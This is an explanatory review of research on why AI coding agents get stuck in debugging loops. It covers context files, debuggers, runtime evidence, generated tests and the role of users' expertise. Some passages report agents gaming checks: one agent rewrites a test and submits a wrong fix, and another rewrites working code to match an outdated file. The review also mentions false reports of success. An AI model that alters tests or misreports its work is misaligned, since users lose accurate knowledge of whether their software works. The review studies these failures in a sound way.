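| Context file | Commands, conventions and facts that the code doesn't show | A line stating that the payment company treats two spellings of an address as two customers |
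| Code search | Where things are in the current code | A list of every page that uses `clean_email` |
| Stored memory | What happened in earlier sessions | A record of Monday's change and the reason for it |
| Documentation server | How an outside library or service works now | The payment company's rules for looking up a customer |

Documentation servers let an agent look up the current version of a library. A model learns how to use a library from its training data, so it may otherwise write code for an outdated version. The development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, adds a warning about this to projects' context files. A documentation server can connect to the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), any compatible agent framework can use an MCP server's tools without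 code changes. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) describes a server for one scheduling library that lets the agent request the entry for a single function, which may be about 500 tokens long, instead of loading the whole manual.

Context files are common, and researchers have tested them much more than the other three tools. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. The typical project's instructions ran to about 800 words. Roughly half were rules, and the rest described the project or listed things like commands.

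### The ETH Zurich evaluation

The largest test of whether context files help agents solve tasks is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026, later revised), a paper mainly from ETH Zurich. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had committed a context file, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, whose repositories had no such files.

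Four agents attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file that a model had generated using the harness's own setup command. On the 138 tasks, they also made an attempt with the developers' file. These are the percentages of those tasks solved:

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
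| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, the developers' files added 2.4 percentage points. The p-value was 0.21, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if the files did nothing. Most of the gain came from Qwen, the weakest model. The other three gained only 0.5 points on average, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse with the file.

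Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points on these tasks and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost per task by 23% on these tasks and 20% on SWE-bench Lite, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

### Why following instructions doesn't fix the bug

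The agents did use the files. They ran uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than once in 100 tasks when it didn't. With a context file, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost.

But many instructions cover how to work in the project, such as how to install packages, and an agent can follow these exactly and still misdiagnose the bug. The benchmark measures only whether the tests pass at the end.

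Other parts of the files described how the project was organised. Gloaguen and colleagues found that these overviews didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before it first opened or changed a file that needed changing. The agents could already navigate the project by searching. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that most failed runs had changed the right files, so finding them isn't usually the main obstacle.

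Much of the information in the context files was also available elsewhere in the repositories. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation, generated context files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. A vibe-coded project with no other documentation may therefore gain more from a context file than these repositories did with their documentation intact, though the gain was small even in this test.

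### How sure can we be that there is no effect?

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that there is none, because the study may have been too small to detect it. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, therefore used an equivalence test, which asks how large a difference the data can rule out. It works like this:

1. Choose a margin, such as 10 percentage points.
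2. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the ones tested, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference in success with and without context. Do this 10,000 times.
3. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of these differences.
4. If the whole range lies within the margin, treat the two conditions as equivalent to within that margin.

A range from −6 to +8 points, for example, would pass with a margin of 10 but not with a margin of 5.

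Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition. In one condition the context file was always in the prompt, and in another the agent could consult a set of wiki pages when it wanted to:

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No context | 53.3% | 58.8% |
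| Context file always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Results across conditions were equivalent to within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. A useful effect could still exist within those limits, and the limits are less certain than they sound. Most tasks either passed every time or failed every time in all conditions, which narrows the range but provides little evidence about tasks where context could make a difference. In Khatri's simulation, a study of this size missed a true 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

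Khatri examined four tasks that the agent had nearly solved, and found that none failed because the agent lacked a fact that a general context file would contain. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. In another, the agent wrote the right optimisation but with a bug in it. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. The experiment didn't test whether a fact written for the specific task would have helped.

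### Do context files make agents faster or slower?

An earlier study seems to contradict the cost figures from Zurich. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and median output tokens fell by 17%. They looked at 50 of the results to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't test whether the changes were correct.

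Lulla and colleagues suspect that the agent needs to explore less when it has the file. For such small jobs (at most 100 changed lines in five files), that seems more plausible than Khatri's suggestion that the saving comes from the mechanics of putting a file in the prompt. A longer prompt doesn't explain why the agent wrote less and finished sooner.

The contents of the file probably matter too. Discouraging slow tests may save time, and asking for more tests raises costs. One of Khatri's repositories has a context file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt was about 10 minutes shorter with the file. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such effect. In the Zurich study, removing the section on testing from generated files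 cut GPT-5.2's costs by 16–21% without a significant change in success.

### Which rules help?

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that it had solved once or twice in three tries. It solved 50.0% without rules and 56.9% to 63.8% with rules, depending on which of seven sets it was given. Randomly chosen rule files did as well as carefully selected ones, and rules for the wrong kind of programming helped about as much as rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues infer that having rules makes the model work more carefully, almost regardless of what the rules are.

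A simpler explanation is that the runs without rules happened to go badly. All seven comparisons use those same runs, so a bad result there would make every set of rules look helpful. In a second experiment on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, averaged over three rounds. The seven sets of rules average 59.6%, which is no improvement over that baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a set of 18 rules on 35 tasks by removing one rule at a time. Removing any one of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than 5 points, and removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered it the most, by 20 points. Removing any one of four positive instructions, such as "handle edge cases", raised it by more than 5 points. The other 11 rules made little difference. With so few tasks, this is only a hint that prohibitions work better. But a ban on unrelated changes makes sense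 for debugging, because it limits the code in which a fix can cause a regression.

### When the file is out of date

Agents' tendency to follow instruction files becomes a problem when a file is out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

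Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the context file as user instructions, while the code arrives as tool output. Models are trained to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of the agent.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file nearly reversed the result. The sentence said that existing code takes precedence over conflicting documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and all tests passed.

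In a debugging loop, however, the code may be wrong. Suppose Anna's shop had a context file with a line about preserving capitals in addresses. After Monday's faulty fix, the file would be right and the code wrong, and the extra sentence could lead the agent to trust the code over the file. Xu and Wu tested only cases where the file was out of date. The sentence also told the agent to report every conflict it found, which is useful whether the file or the code is wrong.

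### Getting agents to follow the rules

Programmers often complain that agents forget their rules as a session goes on. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this with one trivial rule, to begin every new or changed function with a certain comment. Over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, McMillan found no detectable effect on compliance from the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in it, or a contradictory rule in another file. But compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions. The odds of compliance dropped by about 5.6% with each one, though not steadily, and the first lapse typically came at the fourth function.

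One remedy is to make the agent prove it followed a rule. In Ma, Wang and colleagues' *ZORO* (2026), a model first attaches the relevant rules to each step of the coding agent's plan. The agent must then submit evidence for each strict rule, such as a piece of code or a test result. If it tries to mark a step as finished without this evidence, a program blocks it and lists the rules that still lack evidence, which also puts them back at the end of the context.

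Ma and colleagues tested this on nine feature-building tasks with Sonnet 4.6 in Cline, another harness, with one run per task in each condition:

| Measure | Ordinary context file | Full Zoro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rules followed | 51% | 80% |
| Rules about the code itself | 59% | 75% |
| Rules about how to work | 35% | 87% |
| Required features completed | 64% | 77% |

The improvement in features could be chance, and Zoro used about four times as many tokens. The scoring was stricter than in the Zurich study, since a single violation anywhere in a session counted as a failure. That may be why the 51% in the ordinary condition looks low compared with how well agents followed instructions in Zurich.

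Rules about how to work matter most for preventing false reports of success. One example is "Test both login and the card lookup before reporting a fix", and nobody can tell from the finished code whether the agent obeyed it. Enforcing such a rule with a program has limits too, because the agent supplies the evidence and the program could accept a test based on a wrong diagnosis.

A script is simpler for rules that a machine can check. According to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), vendors' guides describe context files as advice that isn't guaranteed to be enforced, and recommend hooks for hard limits. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every commit. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a system that turns the instructions in a context file into scripted checks.

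### Code search, memory and documentation

There is much less evidence about the other tools. Khatri's wiki condition comes closest to a test of looking up stored knowledge on demand. For two of the three repositories, the wiki was 10 to 18 times as long as the context file, but the agents solved no more tasks with it than with the file.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes several ways a lookup can fail: the information doesn't exist, the search misses it, it is poorly placed in the context, it isn't sufficient, or the model doesn't use it. A better search tool fixes only the second of these. It wouldn't have helped in Anna's shop on Monday, because the agent never ran a search.

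*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that each model usually has a point beyond which opening more files is associated with failure. Harder bugs may be the reason, as with long runs.

Stored memory, like handover notes, can preserve mistakes, and Jarmak advises keeping the original record of events alongside any shorter notes. Good evidence on whether documentation servers help with debugging is hard to find. They should help most when a fix fails because the model's knowledge of a library is out of date, and not at all when the mistake is in the project's own logic.

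### What about a session that is already stuck?

The experiments with context files all start from a new session and a fairly clear task, whereas a user stuck in a debugging loop often has a vague description of the fault and several failed patches in the code.

One result suggests that the bug description matters more than the context file. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench issues as detailed reports, with steps to reproduce the bug and the expected behaviour. With these reports and no context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. A user's own description would probably help less, because the model that wrote the reports could see the correct fix, although it was told not to reveal it.

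Programmers have a reasonable argument for context files that these benchmarks don't test. Ma and colleagues interviewed ten experienced programmers, who largely believed that the files improved their agents' work. The programmers wanted the agent to follow their design and way of working without having to be told again in every session. An agent that follows the team's conventions saves someone work even if it solves no more tasks, and a benchmark that only runs tests doesn't measure that saving.

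*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they changed rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition. Such a rule records something the agent has just shown it doesn't know, which a generated overview can't do. This could stop an alternation like the one in Anna's shop. Tang and colleagues' low figure for context loss isn't evidence against that, because it covers only things lost within a conversation.

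The drawback is that the rules pile up. One of the interviewed programmers said that when the file became too bloated, the agent began applying rules where they didn't belong. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites work by Chakrabarti showing that recording the reason for an instruction makes it easier to remove later and can help agents follow it better. Yet 74% of the instructions in Zarzycki's survey had no stated reason. For Anna's shop, a useful line would be: "Keep capitals when looking up saved cards, because the payment company treats different spellings as different customers." If the shop changes payment companies, the owner will know the line may no longer apply.

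## Does it help to let the agent watch the program run and test its fixes?

Context files describe a project in general, but to fix a particular bug, an agent also needs to know what the program did when it failed. Error messages often contain little of that information.

### What an error message leaves out

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Python program that downloads a table of Titanic passengers and calculates the median of the "Price" column. The program crashes with an error message that includes `KeyError: 'Price'`, which means the table has no column with that name. The column may have another name, the download may have returned the wrong file, or the table may contain no prices. The error message fits all three, and reading the code doesn't help because the answer is in the downloaded data. The agent pauses the program at the failing line, prints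 the column names and finds "prix", the French word for price. It then fixes the bug with a single edit.

The column names are runtime evidence, information about what a program did or contained while it was running. A log line records a value whenever the program reaches a certain point. A debugger stops the program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, so programmers can inspect the variables and then run the code one line at a time. For a website, they can also read the errors in the browser's console or take a screenshot. *WatchPoint* (2026) automates this for web development. When a test fails, one agent inspects the live page, another checks the state of the project, and the coding model gets their observations before it tries again.

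### The first experiments

Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, built LDB, an early system that gives a model runtime evidence. It works on a short program that has failed a test:

1. LDB divides the program into blocks, which are stretches of code without any branches.
2. It runs the failed test and records the values of the variables after each block.
3. The model compares each block with the task description and judges whether the block is correct.
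4. The model rewrites the program. The cycle repeats until the available tests pass or ten rounds are over.

GPT-3.5 solved 73.8% of HumanEval's problems without debugging and 82.9% with LDB, which shows the model real values from running its code. It solved 81.1% with self-debugging, where the model explains its code line by line without seeing those values. Self-debugging almost stopped improving after two rounds, while LDB was still improving at the tenth. *Debug like a Human* argues that this is because each run gives the model new facts, while explaining its own code soon stops providing any.

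That explanation is plausible, but the final difference between the two methods is only three problems out of 164.

Yuan and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, then let agents operate a debugger themselves. Their environment, debug-gym, gave each agent up to 50 steps and ten rewrites per bug. These are the percentages solved on SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five rewrites |
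| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| o3-mini | 8.5 | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| o1-preview | 10.7 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 48.4 | 52.1 |

They added the last condition because, on simpler tasks, rewriting had solved most of what it could in the first few attempts and almost nothing in the last few. The results suggest that after several failed fixes, it's better to start investigating than to ask for another fix.

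But the agents without a debugger could do little except read files, rewrite them and run the tests. Python's debugger can also execute any line of Python, so the agents that had it could experiment as well as inspect the running program. Current coding agents can already experiment on the command line.

### Do current agents need a debugger?

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, compared the two tools directly. One agent had a command line but no dedicated debugger tool, and the other had a debugger but no command line. Both attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified three times with each of two open models. These are the percentages solved:

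| Runs | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, with the command line | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| One, with the debugger | 49.6 | 40.3 |
| Two, both with the command line | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| Two, one with each tool | 60.3 | 60.0 |

The last two rows count a task as solved if at least one of the two runs succeeds. For the mixed pair, suppose the command-line agent solved a task in c of its three runs and the debugger agent in d of its three. The estimated chance that a pair of runs solves the task is

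1 − (3 − c)(3 − d) / 9

If c is 2 and d is 1, for example, the chance is 1 − 2/9, or 78%. Averaging this chance over all tasks guards against reading too much into a single pair of runs, where each agent solves some bugs that the other misses and the debugger therefore looks useful for certain bugs. Most of that apparent specialisation disappeared over three runs.

The command line therefore seems to work better for these models, perhaps partly because they have had more practice with it. Runtime evidence may still be useful, since an agent with a command line can also get it by adding print statements.

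In their early runs, Magnuson and colleagues also saw the debugger agent get stuck in a loop, alternating between failing tests and edits without ever looking at the program's state, until its budget ran out. They then blocked editing until the agent had used the debugger successfully at least once. This reduced the problem, but they don't report by how much.

They took this idea from Garg and Huang (2026), in *Debug2Fix*, who tested it on 186 bugs in Java projects. These are the percentages fixed:

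| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debugger | 60.2 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Main agent has the debugger | 60.8 | 70.4 | 64.5 |
| Subagent has the debugger | 64.0 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Subagent has it, and editing is blocked until the first use | 73.1 | 82.3 | 85.5 |

Agents that could run the debugger themselves rarely did. In the last two set-ups, the main agent could instead ask a subagent a question such as "What is the value of this variable at this line?", and the subagent ran the debugger and reported back.

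Most of the gain comes from blocking edits. But Garg and Huang didn't test a subagent that investigates without a debugger, so the gain may come largely from making the agent investigate before it edits, or from the subagent's extra work.

One example is a bug in faker, a Python library that generates made-up data. Asking for a date within the past week caused a crash with an "empty range" error. The agent without a debugger repeatedly added print statements and edited the code, then rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix. The subagent used a debugger to step through the program and saw that a function meant to return the current time was returning 1 January 1970.

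An agent can get a correct diagnosis and still write a bad fix. Garg and Huang examined 50 failures in which the agent had called the subagent. In 17, the subagent answered correctly but the main agent wrote a wrong or incomplete fix. In 18, the debugging session never started properly, often because the project didn't build.

The newest models need less help, at least on short programs. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) tested Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 on 610 one-line faults planted in solutions to programming puzzles. Given only the code and the puzzle's description, the models found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults. They found 96.7% to 99.9% when the researchers rewrote the programs to be more confusing.

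On the rewritten programs, telling the models to use a debugger and run experiments raised Luna's score by 2.1 percentage points and Qwen's by 1.3, but they used 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the models used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. They mostly ran small test scripts or read the code, and still got most of the benefit.

The original puzzle solutions were typically 8 to 19 lines long, and each had an exact description of what it should do. A vibe-coded shop's code is longer and has no such description. Its bugs may also depend on a customer's data or a payment company's reply, which the agent can't find by reading the code.

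### A product built on runtime evidence

Cursor launched a Debug Mode for its code editor on 10 December 2025. According to Cursor's *Debug Mode*, it works like this:

1. The agent reads the relevant files and lists several possible causes.
2. It adds log lines that send data to a small server on the user's computer.
3. It tells the user which steps to follow to trigger the bug, and the user follows them.
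4. The agent reads the logs and identifies the cause.
5. It makes a small fix, often just a few lines.
6. The user repeats the steps. If the bug is gone, the agent removes the log lines.

This arrangement suits people who can't read code, because they only have to use the program and say what happened. Cursor recommends Debug Mode when the obvious fixes have failed, and says its ordinary mode is faster for simple errors with a clear message.

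Cursor publishes no success rates for Debug Mode. In the replies to Cursor's announcement, one user describes spending about $150 on a bug while Claude Opus 4.5 went in loops, then solving it with Debug Mode in 30 to 60 minutes. Another complains that Debug Mode only adds print statements and doesn't set breakpoints. A third found that its log lines used the wrong network address inside an Android emulator, which caused connection failures. These are anecdotes, and people who succeeded may be more likely to post.

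JetBrains' *Debug Mode* takes the other approach. Its agent sets breakpoints and inspects values in a live debugger instead of editing the code.

### One bug, step by step

A user can ask an agent to follow the same steps in any harness. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example that shows what each step is for, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy.

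Astropy has a function that reports which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. In one user's model, outputs 1 and 2 depend on inputs 1 and 2, output 3 depends only on input 3, and output 4 only on input 4. But when the user grouped the last two parts into a submodel, Astropy reported that outputs 3 and 4 each depended on both inputs 3 and 4. The program didn't crash, so there was no error message.

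Xiang and colleagues gave this bug to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent confirmed the wrong output, edited the code without knowing the cause, ran its script again and got the same output. It then tried another approach and got stuck repeating this cycle. A version of the agent with an ordinary debugger called it 29 times without clear progress.

A more disciplined session could go like this, using the values that Xiang and colleagues recorded:

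1. Reproduce the bug with a failing test. The test builds the grouped model and expects the correct table of dependencies. It should fail before any edit, and for the reported reason.
2. List rival causes. The table for the inner group might already be wrong, the function `_cstack` might damage it while joining the two tables, or a later step might do so.
3. Add a log line that separates them. It prints the inner table that `_cstack` receives and the joined table it returns. The inner table is correct, with rows 1, 0 and 0, 1. In the joined table, the same part has become 1, 1 and 1, 1, so `_cstack` is at fault.
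4. Change one thing. A line in `_cstack` fills that part of the table with ones, and the fix is to copy in the values it received.
5. Rerun the failing test, then the whole test suite.

The agent's loop would have ended at step 3 if the agent had gone back to the list of causes when its fix failed. It could already reproduce the bug and noticed the failure, but it went straight on to another edit. Going back to the list after every failed fix makes the agent find out something new before it edits again.

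Step 5 catches other kinds of stall. If the agent wrongly believes the bug is gone, the failing test should show that it isn't. Running the whole suite would have stopped the agent from going back and forth in Anna's shop, if it had saved Monday's login check as a test. That test would have failed when the agent removed the lowercasing on Tuesday, before it reported success.

Xiang and colleagues' solution is a debugger that shows a whole function call at once, including its inputs, its output and what each line changed. Adding it to two existing agents increased the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%.

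### Can the agent write the test itself?

It is hard to write a test that correctly reproduces a bug. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three systems that specialise in writing such tests. An agent with GPT-5.4 fixed 74 of 100 bugs when it wrote its own test and 71 to 73 when it worked from a test by one of these systems. Depending on the system, 30 to 58 of the 100 tests failed even on the correctly repaired program, so the agent should not have been trying to pass those tests.

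Other generated tests were valid but covered only part of the bug. In one case, the web framework Django displayed Chinese characters as codes on pages for editing data and pages for viewing it. The generated test covered only the editing pages. The agent fixed those, saw the test pass and submitted its work, leaving the viewing pages broken.

SWE-Doctor, a system by Guo and colleagues, writes a separate test for each behaviour the bug report mentions. It then runs the tests under a debugger and passes the findings to the repair agent as evidence about the cause, so even a flawed test can be useful. Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor raised the share of bugs fixed from 50.5% to 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, but only from 73.7% to 75.7% on SWE-bench Verified. On a sample of 50 harder bugs, removing the debugging stage lowered the number fixed from 28 to 24, which is too small a difference to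 support a firm conclusion about that stage alone.

Writing more tests doesn't seem to help by itself. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then told four models to write either more or fewer test files. No model's total changed by more than 13 of 500 tasks, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

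The study counted only new files with typical test names, so an agent that ran the project's existing tests or typed a quick check into the command line wouldn't count as writing tests. Those files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, so the agents were using many of their "tests" to watch the program run.

A model's test can also repeat the mistake in its code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for programs with known faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, and tests written before any code caught 25%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect, but the difference suggests that models treat existing code as a guide to what the program should do. Asking them to reason step by step didn't remove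 the effect.

In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when a model made up both the test inputs and the expected answers, its solutions scored up to 40% higher on its own tests than on the real ones. The gap was at most 5% when the model supplied only the inputs and the answers came from a correct program. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in the expected answers, which a user can often provide without reading any code. For example, the owner of Anna's shop knows that Anna should be able to log in with either spelling and pay with her saved card.

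There is much less evidence about independent reviewer agents. The Bun rewrite used them but had no comparison to show how much they contributed, and no controlled study seems to have tested them on stalled debugging loops. Konstantinou and colleagues' result suggests that one sensible use of a reviewer is to have it write a test from the bug report before it sees the fix. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coding agent, though, may misread the report in the same way.

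### Bugs that are hard to reproduce

Some bugs depend on timing, for example when two customers buy the last item at the same moment. If such a bug appears in one run out of ten, a single clean run after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Even a useless fix would be followed by ten clean runs about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Adding log lines can also slow the program slightly and make the bug disappear while the agent is looking for it.

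Tests can miss visual bugs. For example, a test that looks for the "Buy" button in the page's code will pass even if a picture covers the button. A screenshot can reveal the problem, but only if the agent or the user knows how the page should look. One user of Cursor's Debug Mode reports that after he told the agent which step had failed and attached a screenshot, it found the cause of the bug in the next round.

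Many web bugs appear only after a particular series of clicks. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) collects 200 of them from real applications. Agents normally have to find each bug before fixing it. When the researchers gave them a detailed description of the bug instead, all five agents tested passed about 96% of the tasks, so these bugs aren't hard to fix once found. A user's description will usually be less complete, but someone stuck on such a bug may help the agent more by writing down exactly what they clicked than by asking for another fix.

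## Does the user's own skill decide who gets unstuck?

How well a user can describe a bug depends partly on what they know about programming, such as where a browser shows its error messages, and about the subject of the program, such as how a shop's payments should work. In the largest study of the question, users who understood their task got out of trouble more often than novices, but people with software jobs had only slightly more success overall than people in other occupations.

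### Success and knowledge in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. The company was studying its own product, and it relied on language models to rate the transcripts. They rated four things:

- Expertise is how well the user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude judged this from how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked it to check, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.
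- Success means that the user achieved what they set out to do. For a "verified" success, there also had to be hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit.
- A session was in trouble if the transcript showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user.
- A troubled session was abandoned if it failed and ended without a single line of code written.

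Expertise in this sense differs from programming skill. A senior engineer asking their first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

These are the results, adjusted for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software:

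| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

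Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be almost as useful as mastery.

But the ratings don't fully separate what users know from how their sessions went. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence needed to verify a success. Partial success doesn't require that evidence, and novices still did clearly worse on it. But a user whose session goes badly may look less knowledgeable in the transcript than they are.

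Another weakness of the figures for troubled sessions is that a user's complaints count as a sign of trouble. An expert may object to a small flaw that a novice wouldn't notice. If so, the experts' troubled sessions included more mild cases, which were easier to rescue. The abandonment figure also misses many stalled debugging loops, because it excludes sessions in which the agent has written code. A novice who gives up after ten failed fixes is therefore not counted.

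Even so, it makes sense that knowing the subject would help. For example, the owner of Anna's shop could have told the agent on Wednesday that login had worked until Tuesday's fix, without knowing how to program.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success. Anthropic suggests they may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

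This comparison groups users by occupation, which a model could infer from clues in about 70% of sessions. Many scientists and managers can program, so the groups don't separate people who can read code from people who can't. People who choose a tool like Claude Code are probably also more comfortable with computers than most of their colleagues.

### Do beginners say that they struggle more?

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders in February 2026. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and compared 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5. These are the median answers to the four statements most relevant to getting stuck:

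| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I usually need several prompts to get usable results | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I sometimes abandon a task when the AI's output gets too messy or buggy | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

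The groups didn't differ significantly on the first two statements, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that novices abandon more of their troubled sessions. But non-developers were significantly more likely than professionals to prompt again, and more likely than both other groups to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

Results for the second and fourth statements may differ because "abandoning a task" can mean different things. A professional may discard the AI's messy code and write the program by hand, while a non-developer may have to drop the project. Both would agree with the second statement. The survey was also too small to detect modest differences reliably, so it doesn't show that the groups struggle equally.

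The two studies mostly measure different things. Anthropic used models to judge how particular sessions ended, whereas survey respondents described what usually happens to them. Someone who accepts a program with a hidden bug may report no struggle. Professionals were also much more likely to vibe code for work (68.5%, against 27.8% of non-developers). If their tasks were harder, struggling about as much as non-developers would suggest they were coping better.

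The studies roughly agree where they are most comparable. The survey's groups are more like the occupation categories in Anthropic's study than its expertise ratings, and occupation made little difference to success in that study. Both studies also suggest that the least experienced users are more likely to give up when something goes wrong. But three quarters of the survey's participants used ChatGPT, and only 5.6% of the non-developers used any version of Claude, so many of them may never have used a coding agent.

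Fawzy and colleagues also looked at whether practice explained the differences between groups. People who spent more time coding without AI were less likely to respond to an error with another prompt and more likely to check the AI's code before using it. Once the analysis included time spent coding without AI and how much people vibe coded, their group no longer mattered. But none of these factors significantly predicted who gave up on debugging.

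### What skilled users do differently

In *Vibe Coding*, Sarkar and Drosos describe how programmers use their skill when an agent's code fails. They analyzed in detail five videos from spring 2025, in which four skilled programmers worked for over eight hours in total. One of them got a blank screen, went straight to the browser's console and found the error. The same programmer later noticed that the application was trying to connect to the wrong database, and corrected the settings file by hand. Another used error messages and the browser's record of network requests to form a theory about the cause, checked it, and then told the model exactly what to change. A third traced an error in new code to an older bug that the new code had exposed.

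These programmers did much of what disciplined debugging requires of an agent, such as looking for evidence before the next edit. They switched to editing by hand when a change was too small to be worth a prompt, when the AI's code was nearly right, and often when they were debugging. To stay true to Karpathy's description of vibe coding, the fourth programmer refused to fix an error by hand and kept prompting instead.

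The videos don't show how much these habits helped, because everyone in them had programming skill. The programmers were also performing for an audience and using models that are now old.

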